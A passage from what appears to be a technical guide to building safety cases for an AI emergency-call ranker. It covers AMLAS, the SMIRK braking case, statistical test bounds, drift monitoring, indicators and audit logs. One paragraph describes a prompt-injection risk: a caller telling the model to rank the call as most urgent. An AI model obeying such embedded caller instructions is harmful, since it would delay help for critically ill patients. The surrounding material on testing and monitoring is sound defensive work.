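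Some violations of rights also do not show up in any single event. Suppose dispatchers catch every misranked call from someone with a strong accent, so that no patient is physically harmed, but these callers wait four minutes longer on average. An analyst examining each call separately would see only ordinary delays. The log needs a separate entry for unequal waiting times, with a requirement that limits the difference between groups.

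Setting that limit is harder than finding the hazard. Engineers can compare a risk of death with the risk that patients faced before the service used AI. This comparison works less well for discrimination, because the old control room may also have been unfair, and matching it would be a poor defence. Engineers can use STPA to add hazards to people's rights to the hazard log, provided that people who understand those rights take part, but the service will need legal advice on how much inequality, if any, it may accept.

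## Data, training and test results as evidence for the learned component

According to the hazard analysis, the call ranker may rank no more than 1% of critical calls as non-urgent. Suppose the acceptance test used 3,000 recorded critical calls and the ranker ranked 18 of them, or 0.6%, as non-urgent. This appears to meet the limit, but an assessor will want to know where the calls came from, who decided that they were critical, and whether the provider had already used them to improve the ranker. The AMLAS method, from the University of York, covers all of these points.

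### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins and colleagues divide the work into six stages. Each stage has a GSN pattern of the same name, which the developer fills in with the documents from that stage. The six completed arguments make up the safety case for the learned component.

| Stage and pattern | Top claim | Main documents | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets its allocated safety requirements in a defined environment. | Allocated requirements, descriptions of the system and its environment | One argument about development and one about deployment |
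| 2. Safety requirements | The model satisfies the allocated requirements. | Measurable requirements, results of validating them | The measurable requirements are valid, and the model meets them |
| 3. Data | The data are sufficient. | Data requirements, three data sets, data generation log | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| 4. Model learning | The development of the model was sufficient. | Model, development log, internal test results | Internal tests and reasons for the design choices |
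| 5. Verification | The model satisfies each safety requirement. | Verification results and log | Independent tests, mathematical proof or both |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements in the finished system. | Integration test results, log of erroneous behaviour | Tests in realistic scenarios, and a design that tolerates errors |

The scoping argument contains an explicit assumption that the allocated requirements are correct, because the wider safety process has to establish that.

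In the second stage, the developer turns the allocated requirements into ones that a test can measure. Some concern performance, such as the 1% limit, and others concern robustness, the model's ability to cope with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. For example, the ranker might have to give a call the same rank with or without traffic noise in the background. Hawkins and colleagues point out that some errors matter more than others. A car that misreads a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than one that misreads it as 70.

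The developer then collects three data sets: development data for training the model, internal test data for comparing candidate models, and verification data for an independent test of the finished model. The developers must not see the verification data. These data will inevitably have gaps. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The developer has to say which combinations are missing and why that is acceptable.

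In the requirements pattern, the author attaches separate arguments about data and learning to the main argument at small black squares called assurance claim points. These arguments increase confidence in the main argument, but good data and careful training do not count as direct evidence that the model is safe. This is sensible, because a well-documented training process can still produce a bad model.

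In verification, a mathematical proof may establish something less useful than a test does, even though it sounds like stronger evidence. For example, a developer might prove that a model's classification of an image stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues observe that such a proof gives little indication of how the model will perform in the rain.

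### Beyond the learned component

In 2022 the York team published a companion method for whole systems, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE). The developer defines where the system will operate, looks for hazardous scenarios there and decides what the system must do to stay safe in them. Later steps cover the design, failures, operation outside the intended conditions and verification of the whole system. SACE produces the requirements that are assumed to be correct in AMLAS, and the AMLAS argument supports SACE's claim about one part of the design. The team wrote SACE for systems that act by themselves, so the emergency service would have to adapt it for a ranker that only advises.

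ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as a forerunner of a full standard, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in the car industry. It calls for each data set to have its own requirements, design and checks, and for an assurance argument that the AI's errors leave no unreasonable risk.

UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole product. It lists the topics the case must address and common pitfalls, but leaves the manufacturer to choose error limits and defend them to an independent assessor. The list helps prevent omissions, though a careless author could treat it as a mere checklist. The standard also calls for performance indicators, which matter most after release.

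Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error. Its example is a vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend as little time as possible in unsafe zones. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds considerations specific to healthcare.

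### SMIRK, a complete published case

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists several learned driving systems with published assurance work, including part of Baidu's open-source Apollo. The most complete account is of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe what they believe is the first full application of AMLAS by anyone other than its authors.

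When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second model, the anomaly detector, then rejects images that look unlike the training data. If the detection passes this check and a set of simple rules, the car brakes. The conditions are easy, with a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and never more than one pedestrian.

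The hazard analysis identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, although the driver might still brake, or it could brake for no reason, which the driver could not counteract. The table lists four of the requirements and the results on the verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
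| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% (3% in the results) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections. Adding the anomaly detector fixed this, but it also rejected many real pedestrians, so misses within 50 m rose from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement. For the last row, this depends on which limit applies. Misses occurred in 2.3% of sequences, which is above the 1% limit in their list of requirements but below the 3% limit they use in their results.

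The 93% figure also has a weak basis. Borg and colleagues took it from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that it was workable for SMIRK. An assessor could reasonably ask why a system that misses 7% of pedestrians would be safe, and the hazard analysis contains no answer.

The results for different kinds of pedestrian reveal a more serious problem. The verification data contain only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The anomaly detector raised the misses for the woman from 74 to 87 and for the construction worker from 54 to 2,600. Nearly all the misses for the worker were within 50 m of the car. Based on the published counts, SMIRK missed him in about 8% of the images at that distance, above the 7% limit, although the average for all three figures was 3.2%. SMIRK also had to identify pedestrians irrespective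 of their appearance. Borg and colleagues closely examined the results for the child, as the most troublesome group, but did not discuss those for the construction worker.

In 25 tests of the whole system with a pedestrian, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time but still hit the pedestrian twice. In one of these collisions, the pedestrian had started 20 metres away and was running towards the car, which slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. The learned component had met its requirements, so only a test of the whole system could reveal the problem.

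These problems do not make SMIRK a bad piece of work. Outsiders can find them because Borg and colleagues published their data, code and argument. Few companies do the same, and Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability.

### What a test can support

A test is a sample, so a bad AI may pass it by luck. If the call ranker's true error rate were 1%, the probability of no misses in *n* independent critical calls would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 calls. A test on 299 such calls with no misses therefore supports an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. The number of calls needed is roughly three divided by the error rate, so to support a rate below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence, the provider would need about 30,000 calls with no misses.

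Confidence of 95% means that an AI with an error rate at or above the limit would get a test result this good no more than 5% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

The same reasoning works when there are some misses. With 18 misses in 3,000 calls, the upper 95% bound is about 0.89%, because an AI with that error rate would have a 5% chance of making 18 misses or fewer. This supports the 1% claim. Across the 8,000 critical calls in a year, the best estimate is 48 misranked calls, and the bound corresponds to 71. The margin is thin, since the bound would have been 0.97% with 20 misses and just over 1% with 21.

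### What the calculation takes for granted

The bound is valid only if the test calls are independent, but several people often ring about the same accident. Suppose the 3,000 calls came in pairs about the same incident, and the AI always ranked both calls in a pair alike. The provider would then have only 1,500 independent results, with 9 misses. The error rate would still be 0.6%, but the upper bound would rise to about 1.05%, so the test would no longer support the claim. The provider can avoid this by using one call per incident.

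SMIRK's verification data are a more extreme case, with 208,884 images from fewer than 2,000 simulated scenarios. The effective sample size for judging whether SMIRK recognises people whatever their appearance is closer to three.

The test calls must also resemble the calls that the service will receive, which is goal G5 in the call ranker's diagram. Suppose 2,700 of the 3,000 test calls came in during the day, with 11 misses, and 300 came in at night, with 7 misses. If 40% of real critical calls come in at night, the expected error rate in use is about 1.2%. A random sample from a full year of calls would avoid this mismatch. If the provider cannot get one, it can weight the results to match the real mix, though the small number of night calls would make the estimate less certain.

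AMLAS (Hawkins et al.) calls for verification data that test the model "to breaking point", with an emphasis on difficult conditions. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but difficult calls are not a random sample, so the error rate on them does not estimate the rate in use. The provider needs a random sample to support the 1% claim and a separate set of difficult calls to look for failures.

An assurance case that relies on simulated data also needs a separate argument that the simulator is realistic enough. In SMIRK's simulator, almost nothing except the clouds varied between scenarios, and Borg and colleagues accept that this limited what the system could learn about objects other than pedestrians.

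Labels can be wrong as well. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for examining retinas whose measured errors fell by 30%, with no change to the model, when three specialists settled the labels by discussing their disagreements instead of by majority vote. If the clinicians labelling calls for the call ranker had overlooked three critical ones that the AI also ranked as non-urgent, there would be 21 misses, and the bound would exceed 1%.

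Finding those three calls would be hard. Critical calls are 2% of the total, so a random sample with 3,000 critical calls would also contain about 147,000 others. If clinicians listened again to a random 1,000 of those others, they would probably find none of the three. A better check is to use hospital records to identify patients who turned out to be seriously ill, then have clinicians who do not know the AI's ranking listen to those patients' calls again.

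A test also loses its value if the provider uses it repeatedly. An AI with a true error rate of 1% has about a 3.5% chance of making 20 or fewer misses on 3,000 calls. If the provider tried 20 such versions and their errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one would pass is about 50%. Real versions make many of the same errors, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 3.5%. The emergency service can prevent this by keeping the test calls itself, recording every attempt and using new calls after a failure. In the SMIRK project, one company led the model's development and engineers from another led its verification.

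Finally, the test may include too few calls from a group that has its own limit, such as callers with a strong accent. If this group makes 500 critical calls a year, it would account for about 188 of the 3,000 test calls. Even if the AI missed none of these, the upper bound on its miss rate for the group would be about 1.6%, which is too high to support the claim. The service would need at least 299 such calls, which take about seven months to arrive. Even then, if the AI's true miss rate for the group were 0.6%, it would have only about a one-in-six chance of handling all 299 without a miss. Realistically, the service needs several years of recordings, or calls from other services with similar callers.

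The author can add these premises to the diagram. G4 originally covered only the result of the test, so it needs new wording:

- G3 (goal): The AI ranks no more than 1% of critical calls as non-urgent.
  - G4 (goal): On calls like those in the test, the AI's error rate is below 1%, at 95% confidence.
    - Sn1 (solution): Acceptance test report, results for critical calls
    - G21 (goal): Each test call concerns a different incident.
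      - Sn6 (solution): Sampling record
    - G22 (goal): Labelling errors are too few to push the upper bound over 1%.
      - Sn7 (solution): Comparison of labels with hospital records
    - G23 (goal): Nobody used the test calls to develop or select the AI.
      - Sn8 (solution): Access log for the test calls
  - G5 (goal): The recorded calls represent the calls that the service will receive.
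    - Sn9 (solution): Comparison of the test calls with a full year of calls

The claim about callers with a strong accent belongs beside G3, under the strategy of arguing over hazards, because G3 could be true even if that claim were false.

### Systems built on general-purpose models

Suppose the provider sent a transcript of each call to another company's large language model, with written instructions for ranking the call, instead of training its own model. The provider could not then support much of the AMLAS argument, because it could not inspect the training data and the log of how the model was developed would belong to the vendor.

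Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain why older methods fit systems built on general-purpose models badly. Developers discover what such a model can do after training it, so nobody can list all the requirements in advance. Its behaviour depends heavily on the instructions and tools around it. The vendor may also change the model without the system owner's agreement. Many of the model's tasks have no agreed right answer to test against.

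Their "discovery-driven" pattern starts with a narrower claim, that the system is safe for certain tasks, in a stated context and under stated controls. The case's author then argues that the controls work, that the developers have explained and dealt with the risks found in testing, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. Lee and colleagues use the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation, but the same argument could be drawn in GSN.

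Testers of the call ranker might discover that the model follows instructions from callers. Someone who says "tell the computer that this is the most urgent call" could move to the top of the list and delay help for a patient in cardiac arrest. The provider might then instruct the model to ignore such requests, but only more tests could provide evidence that it does.

Lee and colleagues distinguish limits that the surrounding system imposes from limits that depend on the model's own behaviour. If the provider's software accepts only a permitted rank from the model, an engineer can check that software in the ordinary way. The provider should prefer system-imposed limits where it can, but they cannot help with the main risk, which is that the model gives a permitted rank that is wrong.

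Using a general-purpose model weakens the statistical evidence less than it weakens the rest of the argument. A random sample of 3,000 calls supports the 1% claim just as well as it would for a model the provider trained itself, because the calculation does not depend on how the model was built. But the provider needs to be sure that the test calls were not in the training data, and it cannot check this for a model it did not train. Private recordings are less likely to be in that data than calls that journalists or courts have published.

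Where there is no agreed right answer, developers often argue that the system is no worse than an existing one. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that such arguments often do not establish whether the existing system was itself safe. Some of their own examples are weak in this way. One treats a new language model as safe because it does at least as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety tests. Another accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25, but does not state how uncertain the estimate is. The call ranker's 0.6% would be as unconvincing without its upper bound.

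Another case study, from a different sector, covers an AI system for evaluating tenders, which are bids for government contracts. The lack of a right answer makes its evaluations hard to check, because nobody can observe how a losing bidder would have performed. Clinicians, by contrast, can check a decision against what happened to the patient.

Updates cause the most practical trouble because the test result applies only to one version of the model with one set of instructions. The service takes about four and a half months to receive 3,000 critical calls, so if the vendor replaced its model every three months, the service could not collect enough new calls to test one version before the next arrived. It could use older recordings, but these may be less similar to current calls. The provider should therefore have a contract that keeps the tested version available until the service has tested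 and accepted its replacement.

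## Drift monitoring and keeping the case valid after release

A contract can require the vendor to keep the tested version of the model in use, but callers, illnesses and dispatchers still change. Goal G7 in the call ranker's diagram, which has no support so far, is the claim that monitoring reveals drift before the 1% limit (G3) is no longer met or the claim about dispatcher review (G6) is no longer true.

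### What can change after release

| Change | Example | What the service can see without knowing the correct rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More people call on bad mobile lines. | The change itself, but not whether the AI makes more errors |
| Relation between inputs and correct outputs | A new drug spreads, and "he's asleep and snoring" more often means an overdose. | Usually nothing |
| How people use the system | Dispatchers stop opening low-ranked calls. | The change in behaviour, but not how many patients it harms |

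Statisticians call a change in inputs covariate shift and a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs concept drift, which is harder to detect. In the drug example, callers used to say "asleep and snoring" mostly about people who were drunk, and a low rank was usually right. That has changed, but callers still use the same words and the AI still gives the same rank. Charts of inputs and outputs therefore look normal, and the problem can be seen only in the patients' outcomes.

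Sometimes no monitor is needed to detect drift. If a new treatment for a certain kind of stroke must be given quickly, some calls that used to be non-urgent become critical on the day hospitals adopt it. The service knows the date in advance and can reopen the assurance case on that date.

A change in how people use the system can undermine the case even if callers and illnesses stay the same. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes "practical drift" in aviation, where people gradually relax safety measures to get work done faster. Nothing bad happens at first, so nobody notices that the safety margin has shrunk. Suppose dispatchers catch 36 of the 48 critical calls that the AI misranks in a year. If, after months of good rankings, they catch only 24, the number of uncaught errors doubles from 12 to 24, although the AI is as accurate as before.

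### Two detection methods

The population stability index measures how far the mix of inputs has moved from a reference period. The monitor sorts inputs into groups and calculates:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of group i in the reference period and aᵢ is its share now. Suppose breathing problems rise from 10% to 20% of calls, while injuries fall from 30% to 25% and all other calls from 60% to 55%. The index is about 0.08. A common rule of thumb from credit scoring treats anything below 0.1 as stable, so an illness that doubled the share of calls about breathing would not count as a change. The service should set its own threshold, and a stricter one for kinds of call that the AI handles badly.

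The service can compute the index without knowing the correct answers, and can also apply it to the AI's outputs, such as the share of calls at each rank. Other monitors check inputs one at a time. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, cites the braking system SMIRK as an example of a system that connects such a monitor to a safety case in GSN. But SMIRK's monitor also rejected many real pedestrians, so the model does not necessarily get an unusual input wrong.

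The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, does need correct answers. It keeps a running score that rises with each error and falls slightly with each correct result:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

The weight wₜ is the logarithm of the ratio of the latest result's probability at the feared error rate to its probability at the normal rate. If the normal rate is 0.6% and the feared rate is 1.2%, each misranked critical call adds ln(0.012/0.006), or 0.69, and each correctly ranked one subtracts about 0.006. At the normal rate, there are about 166 correct rankings between misses, more than enough to cancel the 0.69. At the feared rate, there are about 82, which is too few to cancel it, so the score climbs.

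With an alarm level of 4.5, the method would give a false alarm less than once in five years on average. It would detect a doubling of the error rate in about eleven weeks, and a tenfold jump to 6% after about 135 critical calls, or six days.

### Indicators tied to a claim

A safety performance indicator (SPI) tests whether a claim in the assurance case still holds, whereas an ordinary performance measure describes how well a system works. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, require an SPI to have a measured value, a threshold and a link to a claim. They give the example of a camera that misses 1% of objects. Nobody can tell from that figure alone whether the vehicle is safe enough, because safety also depends on its other sensors and on where it drives.

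Locherer and colleagues suggest an indicator for a system that detects people near a machine. Five successive misses count as a violation. Suppose the detector misses a person in 40 of 1,000 video frames. Its detection rate is 96% whether the misses are scattered or all in a row. At 30 frames a second, scattered misses may do no harm, but 40 in a row mean that the machine fails to detect the person for over a second. The indicator distinguishes these two cases, and a violation prompts the developers to look for the cause. To count misses, however, the monitor needs other evidence that somebody was there, perhaps from a second sensor.

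Some violations appear only in data from many vehicles. Koopman and Kane explain that if a safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million km, a single incident does not refute it. Similarly, G3 allows 80 misranked critical calls a year, so a single one does not refute it, and the service has to count them.

In a quarter with 2,000 critical calls, the service should expect 12 misses if the AI's error rate is still 0.6%, as in the acceptance test, and 24 if the rate has doubled. An alarm set at 19 misses would sound falsely in about 4% of quarters, which gives about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It would detect a doubled error rate in about 87% of quarters, but a rise to the 1% limit in only about 62%.

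These figures apply only once the service knows the patients' outcomes, because until then it does not know which low-ranked calls were critical. Misranked patients may also be the hardest to trace, since some die at home or get a lift to hospital. If the service never learned the outcome for 25% of them, it would count only 18 misses on average after a doubling. The alarm would catch the doubling about 44% of the time, so a quarter without an alarm would be very weak evidence that misses had not doubled.

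Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) that a claim can be false even when its indicator shows no violation. Under UL 4600, a violation means that the claim is false. That inference is too strong for a count that depends partly on luck, so the service should treat 19 misses as a reason to investigate.

According to *CUBICS* (2026), run-time monitors usually report only whether a limit has been broken, not how likely a failure is. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) tries a more gradual approach, attaching an indicator to a GSN claim about a learned model that detects traffic cones. A video frame counts as a violation if the model misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten frames without a violation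 raise confidence in the claim slightly, while violations lower it at once.

In the simulation, confidence fell when the model missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them, and then recovered slowly. The simulator provided the true position of every cone, which a real car would not have. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, but a car that misses a cone in one group will often miss it in the next. The method deliberately penalizes violations sharply to be cautious, so the resulting confidence value is not an ordinary probability that the claim is true.

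### From self-adapting software to regenerated diagrams

A dynamic assurance case changes as evidence arrives from the system in use. Ratiu and colleagues credit the idea to a 2015 paper by Denney, Pai and Habli. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents a version for software that changes its own settings. Engineers prepare a GSN argument by hand and leave blanks for evidence that will exist only at run time. Each time the software reconfigures itself, it checks the new settings against a mathematical model and fills in the blanks.

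Calinescu and colleagues tested their software on simulated faults in two systems, an underwater vehicle with three sensors and a currency trading system. The vehicle had to take at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres without using more than 120 joules. When one sensor slowed from four measurements a second to one, the software compared 147 combinations of speed and sensors, switched to a different pair of sensors and updated the argument. With its old settings, the vehicle would have taken only 13 measurements over the same distance. The researchers assumed that the underlying systems and their requirements were correct. The software could supply new evidence for an argument but could not detect omissions in it.

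Denney and Pai went further in 2024 by linking measurements to an estimate of risk. In their example, a neural network works out an aircraft's position from camera images and helps keep it on the centreline while it taxis. One safeguard disconnects the network when its estimates become unreliable. This worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. To get aircraft off the runway sooner, the operators let them stray further before the safeguard acts, and it then works as originally specified in only 6 of 10 operations. Denney and Pai pool the results:

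(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71%

They also update their estimate of how often the runway markings are hard to see. The estimated chance of an aircraft leaving the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. If the operators also delay emergency braking, it reaches 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the original figure and above the approved limit, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

Denney and Pai's indicator allows no more than two failures in ten operations. Their figures are illustrative, and ten operations are very few. A safeguard that still worked 75% of the time, as it did in the tests, would violate this limit about 47% of the time. Their prototype collects data, calculates the indicators and highlights violations in a table, but it does not carry the uncertainty in these estimates through to the final risk.

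In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) automated the drawing of the argument. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slows down when radiation is high and stops when it is critical. When an engineer saves a change to the properties the robot must satisfy, a program checks them against a model of the robot and regenerates the GSN diagram. The full proposal also covers monitoring in use and updates after release, but they built only the design stage and left learned components for later. The diagram therefore reflects the engineers' model and would not change if the real robot behaved differently from it.

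*Weaving the Web of Assurance* (Karpati, Gao and Carte, 2026) proposes storing the claims, design and evidence in one database and generating GSN diagrams from it. Each item of evidence can have an expiry date, so a search can list the claims that depend on old results. Expiry dates could be useful for the call ranker even without the rest of the proposal. If the acceptance test report expired after a year, somebody would have to decide whether last year's calls still resembled this year's. The proposal is conceptual, and none of these four projects reports a trial on a learned component in everyday service.

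### What an update does to the case

Suppose the provider retrains the call ranker on recent calls. The claims and evidence in the diagram are affected differently:

| Part of the case | After retraining |
|---|---|
| G3, G4 and G16: the AI's misses and false alarms | Lapse until the new version passes its own test |
| G19: no unexpected serious errors in the live trial | Lapses, because the trial covered the old version |
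| G23: nobody used the test calls to develop the AI | Lapses if the new training data include those calls |
| G10: dispatchers recognise misranked calls | Uncertain, because the new version may make unfamiliar errors |
| G21 and G22: separate incidents and accurate labels | Stand if the provider uses the same test calls |
| G11 and G15: the screen design and the error rate of unaided dispatchers | Stand |

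Reusing the test calls saves work, but repeated attempts make a bad version more likely to pass by luck. Using new calls avoids this problem but requires new evidence for G21 and G22.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests, as a general rule, that an updated component may need new evidence only for itself if it still meets its guarantees to the rest of the system. If those guarantees change, claims elsewhere may fail too. This rule works well for software, but G10 is an exception because the retrained AI could meet the same 1% limit while making errors that dispatchers have not learned to spot.

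Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 also requires developers to consider whether an update needs new indicators, and to record which version each measurement came from. Without the version record, an update halfway through a quarter would mix the errors of two versions in one count.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan, to check that the system still complies. Locherer and colleagues suggest including safety performance indicators in this plan. For the call ranker, the provider would need data on patients' outcomes from the emergency service, so their contract should cover this. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the monitoring duties apply from 2 August 2026. But the requirements against which the provider must check compliance do not apply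 to Annex III systems until December 2027.

Article 72 covers monitoring. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Article 43 exempts planned changes to systems that keep learning after release, provided the technical documentation describes them.

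The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a similar arrangement called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the procedure for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

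A plan for the call ranker might allow retraining on new calls, but each version could be used only if it missed no more than 20 of 3,000 new critical calls and met the limits on false alarms and on errors for callers with a strong accent. The plan would not cover adding calls in another language. Because critical calls from people with a strong accent take so long to collect, one update a year is probably realistic.

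The FDA examines a plan before the manufacturer can use it. The call ranker's provider assesses its own compliance under the AI Act, so it would also approve its own plan. A vague plan, such as "retrain as necessary to improve accuracy", could cover almost any change. The service should therefore ask to see the test procedure and pass marks before it buys the system.

### Does the alarm come too late?

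When the service has counted 24 misses in a quarter, 24 critically ill patients have already been ranked low, 12 more than expected. A critic could fairly say that the monitoring records harm rather than preventing it. Ratiu and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own argument, since the response to a violation may come too late to prevent losses.

The weight of this objection depends on how fast the AI gets worse. According to G15, dispatchers working alone misjudge at least 1% of critical calls, or 20 a quarter. If the AI's error rate doubled, it would misrank at most four more a quarter than they would, so a slow alarm may be tolerable. A slow alarm would do more harm if the rate suddenly rose to 6%. The running score would detect that rise after about 135 critical calls, of which the AI would misrank about eight. But if outcomes took two months to arrive, the AI would misrank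 about 80 more in the meantime, so getting the outcomes faster would help far more than improving the statistics.

Having clinicians listen to a random sample of low-ranked calls would not solve this. Suppose the AI ranks 300,000 calls a year as non-urgent, and clinicians review 1,000 of them a week. They would find about two misranked critical calls in a normal quarter and four if the error rate doubled, which are too few to distinguish the two cases reliably. The service would do better to look at repeat calls about the same patient and cases where the ambulance crew finds the patient much sicker than the rank suggested. These signs can appear within minutes or hours.

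Lagging indicators measure past harm, while leading indicators warn of future harm. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. But a leading indicator is useful only if it predicts harm, and showing that it does also takes evidence. Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves. For example, a loss without any earlier indicator violation suggests that the warnings are inadequate. If the same violation recurs before the team has finished analysing the last one, the team is falling behind and needs to act immediately. Ratiu and colleagues have not yet tested these checks.

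Applied to the call ranker, the objection shows that G7 promises too much. A count of errors can't reveal that G3 is about to become false. The author should rewrite the goal around how quickly the service finds out and what it does next:

- G7 (goal): If G3 or G6 stops being true, the service finds out and responds before the added risk becomes intolerable.
  - G24 (goal): If the AI's error rate doubles, the quarterly count reveals it with a probability of at least 85%.
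    - Sn10 (solution): Calculation for the alarm at 19 misses
  - G25 (goal, undeveloped): The service learns the outcomes of nearly all critical patients within two weeks.
  - G26 (goal, undeveloped): Repeat calls and crew reports reveal a sudden failure within a day.
  - G27 (goal, undeveloped): The service notices when dispatchers stop reviewing low-ranked calls.
  - G28 (goal, undeveloped): Dispatchers can rank calls safely without the AI as soon as an alarm sounds.

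G24 depends on G25 because the calculation behind G24 assumes that the service knows the outcomes. G28 may be the hardest to support because the service measured its dispatchers' unaided performance before it introduced the AI. After two years of following the AI's rankings, the dispatchers may be worse at ranking calls themselves.

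## Audit logs and override records as evidence of human oversight

The call ranker's assurance case relies on dispatchers to catch critical calls that the AI has ranked too low. So far, the only evidence for that claim (G6) is a design document showing that the screen has a button for changing a ranking. Evidence of how dispatchers use the button has to come from the audit log and override records.

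### What the AI Act requires

Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 of the Act cover logs and oversight. The European Union's 2026 amendment postponed these duties but did not change the wording of the four articles.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, gives three purposes for the log: to identify risks and substantial modifications, to help the provider monitor the system after release, and to help the deployer monitor it in use. It sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of the call ranker decides what to log. Article 12 does not mention overrides.

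Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers and requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article sets no figure for how many errors overseers should catch. A strict lawyer could still argue that oversight that misses most errors fails the opening paragraph's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system.

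*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) points out that a log doesn't discharge these duties by itself. A list of job titles doesn't either. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes companies that offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends instead a named reviewer, that person's authority, the trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

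### What the log has to contain

One entry in the call ranker's log might look like this:

| Field | Example | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Input reference | Recording 20418, first 60 seconds | What information the AI had |
| Model version | Ranker 3.2, settings file 14 | Whether the test results apply to this version |
| Output | Non-urgent, position 31 of 34 | Whether the AI was wrong |
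| Time | Ranked 02:14, opened 02:19, raised 02:20 | How long the patient waited for a review |
| What the dispatcher saw | Positions 1 to 20 until 02:19, then the transcript | Whether the dispatcher could have noticed the error sooner |
| What the dispatcher did | Listened for 40 seconds, raised the call to critical, gave the reason "gasping" | Whether and why the dispatcher intervened |

Engineers tend not to log what the overseer saw. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide that lists 19 common attributes of a record, including the model version, the input data and the outputs, but not what the overseer's screen displayed. Without a record of the display, an investigator cannot distinguish a dispatcher who read the transcript and misjudged it from one whose screen never showed the call.

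The log also needs entries for calls in which dispatchers did not intervene. Override records cover only interventions, so nobody can use them to count the times dispatchers should have intervened but did not. And each entry needs a link to the patient's outcome. AESIA's example of an insulin delivery system includes this kind of information, because the system records blood glucose before and after each dose.

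### Tampering and privacy

After a death, somebody might want to change 02:19 to 02:15. A common way to detect such changes is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. In the scheme of *Mandato* (2026), a system for controlling AI agents, the code for each entry also covers the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

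Here rᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's code, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function applied to the result. To check the log, an auditor recalculates the codes in order and stops at the first mismatch. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that uses the same check.

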